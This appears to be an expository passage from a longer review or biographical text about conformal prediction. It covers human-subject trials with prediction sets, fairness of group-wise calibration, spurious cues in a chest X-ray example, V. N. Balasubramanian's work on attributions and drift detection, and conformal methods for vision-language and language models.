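Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered randomised trial. Each participant practised on 20 examples of one task and then answered test questions. One group had no help, one saw the model's three most likely labels, and one saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers measured how often the top three labels omitted the correct one on calibration data, and used that error rate for the conformal sets. This let them test whether people benefit when the size of the set varies with the model's uncertainty.

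| Task | Possible labels | Model's first choice correct | Top three include truth | Conformal set includes truth | Average conformal set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects photographed from odd angles | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Types of named entity in Wikipedia | 10 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

In all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three labels. The conformal sets included the correct label slightly less often, so better coverage can't explain the difference. People with conformal sets were not always faster than people who worked without help.

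This is good evidence that sets of varying size are more useful than sets of fixed size. It doesn't show that varying sets are better than the model's single best answer, because no group was shown only that answer. The participants were members of the public doing tasks that required no special training, and they saw the correct answer after every question. A radiologist may wait months to learn the correct answer, and has much more to lose from a mistake.

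A follow-up trial complicates the case for calibrating each group separately. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) again used three tasks and randomly assigned people to one of four conditions: no help, ordinary conformal sets, Mondrian sets with equal coverage for each group, or sets from a non-conformal method. They measured how much the sets improved people's accuracy on each group in the data, then took the largest difference in improvement between groups. If accuracy rises by 8 points on one group's cases and by 3 on another's, the difference is 5 points.

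Ordinary conformal sets helped some groups more than others, and Mondrian sets made the inequality worse. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to some groups being harder for the model to classify. To reach the same coverage for those groups, the Mondrian method has to add more labels to their sets, and people do worse with larger sets. It can also remove labels from the easier groups' sets, which helps people even more with those groups. The researchers recommend aiming for equal set sizes instead. That may be fairer when a person makes the final choice, but it would allow the sets to omit the correct label more often for the harder groups, which is a serious drawback if a physician tends to rule out any diagnosis that isn't listed.

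*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two users to show how much accuracy depends on the person using the prediction set. An expert always recognises the right label if it is in the set, while a guesser picks a label from the set at random. With sets of two labels and 90% coverage, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 45%. With ten labels and 99% coverage, the expert improves to 99% but the guesser falls to about 10%. Real users presumably fall in between, so a higher confidence level could make some of them less accurate.

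Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, make the more basic criticism that it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to what decision makers want. A physician can't tell from a set containing "benign" and "malignant" whether the chance of cancer is 2% or 40%, which could determine whether to do a biopsy. A well-calibrated probability would be more useful here. Sets are easier to justify when the aim is to avoid the worst outcome, since the physician can choose the action with the least harmful worst case across the diagnoses in the set. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) cites theoretical work supporting this use, but acknowledges that the practical impact of conformal methods has lagged behind the research.

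### Can the guarantee mislead in a single case?

In the book, Nouretdinov and colleagues write that conformal prediction allows physicians to estimate the risk of a wrong decision "for an individual patient". More recently, *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, recommended the method for personalised medicine on similar grounds. But the guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average across patients, so a physician who reads "95%" as the chance that the prediction is right for this patient may skip a test that the patient needs.

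*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) adds that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use calibration sets that are too small, because the guarantee holds on average for a set of any size. The skin-lesion study used about 500 calibration images. With a 90% target, coverage varies between calibration sets of that size with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If researchers divided the images equally among ten patient groups and calibrated each group separately, the standard deviation for each group would rise to about 4 points.

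Defenders can reply that no method gives useful guarantees for every possible patient without stronger assumptions, and that conformal prediction at least shows its uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes how the method offers more options when the user asks for greater confidence. Critics who warn about small calibration sets also consider the method valuable when there are enough data and users look at the guarantees for their particular calibration set.

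This is a good reply for a hospital, which treats thousands of patients and has reason to care about its overall error rate. But the medical chapter's wording about an individual patient is stronger than the theorem supports.

Researchers can get closer to what matters for a patient by testing the most harmful errors separately. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) did this for three kinds of medical image. The method certified an overall limit of 5% on severe errors in two of them, but couldn't certify a 1% limit in any, because there were too few severe cases. Even if a system makes no errors, it takes 59 independent severe cases to establish with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%, and 299 to establish that it is below 1%. Testing several patient groups at once requires more cases.

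## His later work on explanation and robustness, and his return to conformal prediction

After 2015, Balasubramanian worked mainly on other problems. His papers on choosing models and combining p-values, from April and June 2015, were the last with conformal prediction in their titles until 2026. Most of the work he lists in between is about deep learning. In 2018 he and three co-authors published Grad-CAM++, which highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a neural network's answer. Papers on causality followed in 2019. From 2020 he also published on continual learning, where a model has to learn new things without forgetting old ones.

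On his research page, Balasubramanian describes his group's long-running aim as "learning reliable and robust AI/ML systems in ever-evolving environments". The group now focuses on multimodal foundation models, including their reasoning and safety. He doesn't mention conformal prediction there, so any link between this aim and his thesis is an inference.

Some evidence links his early work on conformal prediction to his later work on explanation and robustness. The book's title includes the word "reliable", and the web page on his later research lists active learning, which was a large part of his thesis. His CV lists him as a reviewer for the main workshop on conformal prediction from 2012, with no end date. But he may simply have moved with his field when deep learning took over computer vision.

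### Valid coverage from a spurious cue

A prediction set shows how uncertain an answer is, but not why the model gave it. This matters because a model can have valid coverage while relying on a spurious cue, a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the data.

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Patients who are too ill to walk to the X-ray department are scanned with a portable machine, which prints a small tag in the corner of the image. Half of the 1,000 calibration patients have pneumonia. The tag appears on 95% of the X-rays of patients with pneumonia and on 5% of the others. The network has learned to rely only on the tag, and gives pneumonia a probability of 0.95 when the tag is there and 0.05 when it isn't.

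Split conformal prediction with ε = 0.10 seems to work very well here. If the nonconformity score is one minus the label's probability, 950 patients have a score of 0.05 and 50 have a score of 0.95. The threshold is the 901st smallest score, which is 0.05. Every prediction set therefore contains exactly one label, which is right for 95% of patients. Calibrating separately for each label doesn't reveal the problem either, because coverage is 95% for both sick and healthy patients.

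Then the hospital buys more portable machines and uses them for everyone, so the network predicts pneumonia for every patient. If half of them still have it, coverage falls to 50% overall and to zero for healthy patients. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the new X-rays are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, but the earlier prediction sets didn't show that this could happen.

### Asking why the model gave its answer

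In *Neural Network Attributions* (2019), Chattopadhyay, Manupriya, Sarkar and Balasubramanian took a causal approach to the question of how much each input changes a network's output. A standard measure is the average causal effect. For an input xᵢ and a value α, it is

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − b,

where y is the network's output and do(xᵢ = α) means setting that input to α while the other inputs vary as usual. The baseline b is the average of the first term over the values that xᵢ can take.

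If we add the tag to every X-ray, the network's average output for pneumonia is 0.95, and if we remove it from every X-ray, the average is 0.05. The baseline, which weights the two equally, is 0.50, so the tag's effect is +0.45 when present and −0.45 when absent. Cloudy patches in the lungs have no effect on the output, but they are correlated with it because patients with pneumonia tend to have both the patches and the tag. A method that measured only correlations could therefore have wrongly attributed the output to the patches. A physician who saw the causal effects could reject the model before the hospital bought any new machines.

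The effects describe the network, not the disease, so they don't mean that tags cause pneumonia. It is also hard to change just one feature of an image. Painting over the tag leaves a grey rectangle that wasn't in the training images, and the rectangle itself may change the network's output.

Attribution usually explains a network after training. Balasubramanian writes that his group has more recently focused on models that are interpretable by design. One of his papers on this, with Anirban Sarkar, Anindya Sarkar and Vijayakeerthy, is *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2022). A typical concept-based model first estimates features people can name, such as cloudy patches or fluid around the lungs, and then uses them to reach its answer. If the model estimates that there are cloudy patches in a lung that is obviously clear, the physician has a reason to distrust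 that particular diagnosis that the prediction set {pneumonia} would not provide.

But the concepts can also hide the cue. The network may learn to predict cloudy patches whenever the tag is present, since this is right for most patients. Its explanation would then sound medical but be false. To detect this, researchers would have to test the concepts on patients who have the tag but no patches, or the patches but no tag.

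An explanation may also change completely when the image changes very slightly. Kamath, Deshpande and Balasubramanian studied this problem in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024). A common test lists the most important pixels before and after a small change to the image and counts how many are on both lists. This can be too strict. If the 100 most important pixels form a vertical line and the line moves one pixel to the right, the overlap drops from 100 to 0, although a radiologist would see the same explanation.

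Stable explanations are easier to trust because they are less likely to be products of noise. But stability can't show that the model's answer has a good basis, since an attribution that pointed to the tag every time would be perfectly stable.

In *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2024), Panda, Kancheti, Sinha and Balasubramanian turned to changes over time. An exchangeability martingale could alert the hospital to a change, but staff wouldn't know whether to investigate the patients or the machines. Interpretable drift detection aims to identify the inputs involved, here the tag. Staff would still have to work out why the tag had become more common. If the hospital had bought new machines, they should stop using the model. If an outbreak had brought in more patients with pneumonia, the tag might be as good a guide as before.

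The best reason to base trust on coverage is that anyone with enough labelled cases can check it. Explanations rarely come with an error rate, and a plausible explanation can make people trust a bad model. Their main advantage is that they can reveal a problem before it causes errors, whereas a coverage test only applies to conditions like those in the test data.

A hospital can also combine them. Once attribution has identified the tag, staff can calibrate separately for each combination of label and tag. Of the 500 calibration patients with a tag, 25 are healthy, and all 25 have a score of 0.95 for their true label. A new X-ray with a tag also scores 0.95 for "healthy", which is normal for that group, so the label stays in the set. "Pneumonia" stays in as well, because the new X-ray has the same score as the tagged patients who had pneumonia. The same happens for X-rays without a tag, so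 every prediction set now contains both labels. This makes the model useless for diagnosis, but the sets accurately reflect that the network ignores the lungs.

### The special issue and the 2026 survey

Balasubramanian returned to conformal prediction in 2024 as a guest editor of a special issue of *Pattern Recognition* on conformal prediction and related methods. *Upcoming events*, a list of conferences and journal issues in the field, gives the other editors as Harris Papadopoulos, who helped introduce split conformal prediction, and Khuong An Nguyen.

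In 2026 Stavan, Tilaganji, Krishnan, Kancheti and Balasubramanian published *Conformal Prediction in the Age of Multimodal Foundation Models*, a 37-page survey chapter in *The Importance of Being Learnable*. Nguyen and Luo (2026) edited that volume for the 80th birthday of Alexander Gammerman, one of the inventors of conformal prediction.

The survey connects Balasubramanian's early subject with his current one. Two of his co-authors, Kancheti and Tilaganji, also work with him on multimodal models, Kancheti on their visual reasoning and Tilaganji on ways to verify it. So far he has returned to conformal prediction more as an editor and reviewer of the field than as an experimenter. A survey mainly covers other people's results, and no other title on his publication list since 2015 mentions conformal prediction.

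### Vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each label, so they can use a label without any training examples of it. This is called zero-shot classification. The conformal guarantee applies to these models as it does to any other, but researchers have to run experiments to find the size of the prediction sets and the effect of distribution shift.

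Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested three conformal methods on well-known vision and vision-language models in *Are Foundation Models for Computer Vision Good Conformal Predictors?* (2026). They found the models well suited to conformal prediction, particularly those that use vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Adapting a vision-language model with a few labelled examples gave better results than using it without any.

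One of the three methods, adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability passes a threshold. It maintained its coverage in several difficult but realistic scenarios, including distribution shift. This is encouraging, but no theorem guarantees APS's coverage under every shift. In the pneumonia example, its coverage would also have fallen sharply when the hospital bought the new machines.

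Fillioux and colleagues also found that adaptive methods produced larger sets after the model's confidence was calibrated, so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A likely reason is that calibration often moves probability from an overconfident first choice to the other labels. Suppose the first choice falls from 0.96 to 0.80, and 20 other labels have 0.01 each. If labels are added until their total probability reaches a threshold of 0.945, the set grows from one label to 16. Recomputing the threshold on the calibrated probabilities can offset some of this growth. Users may therefore have to compromise between trustworthy probabilities and small sets.

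Sharma and Dutta found that good average coverage can still hide failures in particular classes when zero-shot models are applied to shifted data (*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, 2026).

Adding labels causes a different problem, which Sharma and Tapadiya (2026), in *Coverage Hides Churn*, illustrate with a product catalogue that sends an image for manual review whenever its prediction set contains "damaged packaging". A common conformal score for a label c is, up to a constant factor,

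s(c) = q(c) − log[(1/K) Σⱼ exp q(j)],

where q(c) measures how well the image matches the label's description and K is the number of labels. The second term is a kind of average over all the labels, so adding new ones changes the scores of the old ones.

Suppose the catalogue has two labels, "damaged packaging" with q = 2 and "intact packaging" with q = 0. The first has a score of about 0.57. The company then adds "crushed box" and "torn envelope", which match the image better, with q = 4 and q = 3. The score for "damaged packaging" falls to about −1.03, although neither the image nor the description has changed. If the cut-off is 0, the label drops out of the set and nobody reviews the image.

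Sharma and Tapadiya measured this effect in eleven settings, using two models and five image datasets. They calibrated each model on a random half of the labels, added the other half, and compared the decisions about the old labels before and after. Recalibrating after adding the labels preserved the coverage guarantee but changed at least one old decision on 53–90% of new images.

That range makes the effect sound larger than it is, because each image had at least 50 old labels and a single change was enough to count. Recalibration removed 12–53% of the old labels that had been in the sets, which is a more informative measure. Such changes barely affect coverage, which depends only on the true label. In five settings where the researchers added labels but kept the old calibration, coverage of the old classes moved by at most one percentage point, while 60–67% of images had a changed decision.

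Their solution, PrefixCP, scores each label against the list that existed when the company added it, so later additions can't affect the score. Each class still has its own coverage guarantee, because the method uses Mondrian calibration. But PrefixCP produces larger sets than recalibration does. On one dataset of food photographs, its sets averaged 12.15 labels, compared with 11.03 for recalibration.

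PrefixCP also needs labelled examples of every new class, and it preserves old mistakes as well as old successes. Coverage of the worst class ranged from 48% to 84% across the eleven settings, against a target of 90%, and recalibration did little better. Most settings had only 20 calibration images per class, and the worst of 100 or more classes will have low coverage partly by chance.

Balasubramanian's work on continual learning addresses the related problem of adding classes to a model without spoiling what it has already learned. Sharma and Tapadiya cite his survey among research on conformal methods for vision-language models, and note that this research uses a fixed set of labels in its evaluations.

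### When the answer is free text

Many multimodal models write an answer instead of choosing a label. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo review the growing research on conformal prediction for language models. The basic difficulty is that the standard algorithm tests every candidate answer, and free text has too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 fragments. Many sequences also mean the same thing. For example, a physician would accept either "no sign of pneumonia" or "nothing to suggest pneumonia".

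The simplest way around this is to turn the task into a multiple-choice question. The model gives a probability to each of four options, and conformal prediction works as usual. But the guarantee covers only the choice among those options, so it doesn't apply when the same model writes a report and nobody has supplied a list that includes the right answer.

Treating each word fragment as a separate prediction doesn't help much. Even if each fragment's set had 99% coverage, the chance that every set in a 20-fragment answer included the right fragment could be as low as 80%. There is also often no single right fragment, because a good answer can begin in many ways.

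Another approach is to sample several complete answers and use calibration data to decide when to stop, aiming for the set to include at least one acceptable answer 90% of the time. If the model fails to give an acceptable answer to 15% of questions within the maximum number of samples, no stopping rule can achieve more than 85% coverage. The method then has to abstain or add an option such as "something else".

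Repeated sampling can also help estimate how many answers are still missing. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next answer will be new as roughly the share of answers so far that have appeared exactly once. If 5 of 20 answers appeared only once, that chance is about 25%. The method measures how varied the answers are, not whether they are right, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times gets an estimate of zero.

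Long answers are harder because they can be partly true. One solution is to split the answer into claims and delete those with low confidence scores. Researchers choose the cut-off on calibration data so that, for 90% of questions, every remaining claim is true. A poor model can meet this target by deleting nearly everything, much as a poor classifier can achieve coverage by listing nearly every label. Deletion also can't fix omissions, so a report that correctly describes a patient's heart but never mentions the pneumonia still counts as correct because all its claims are true.

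The guarantee also depends on who or what checked the calibration answers. If another language model checked them, the 90% refers to claims which that model marks as correct, and the two models may make the same mistakes.
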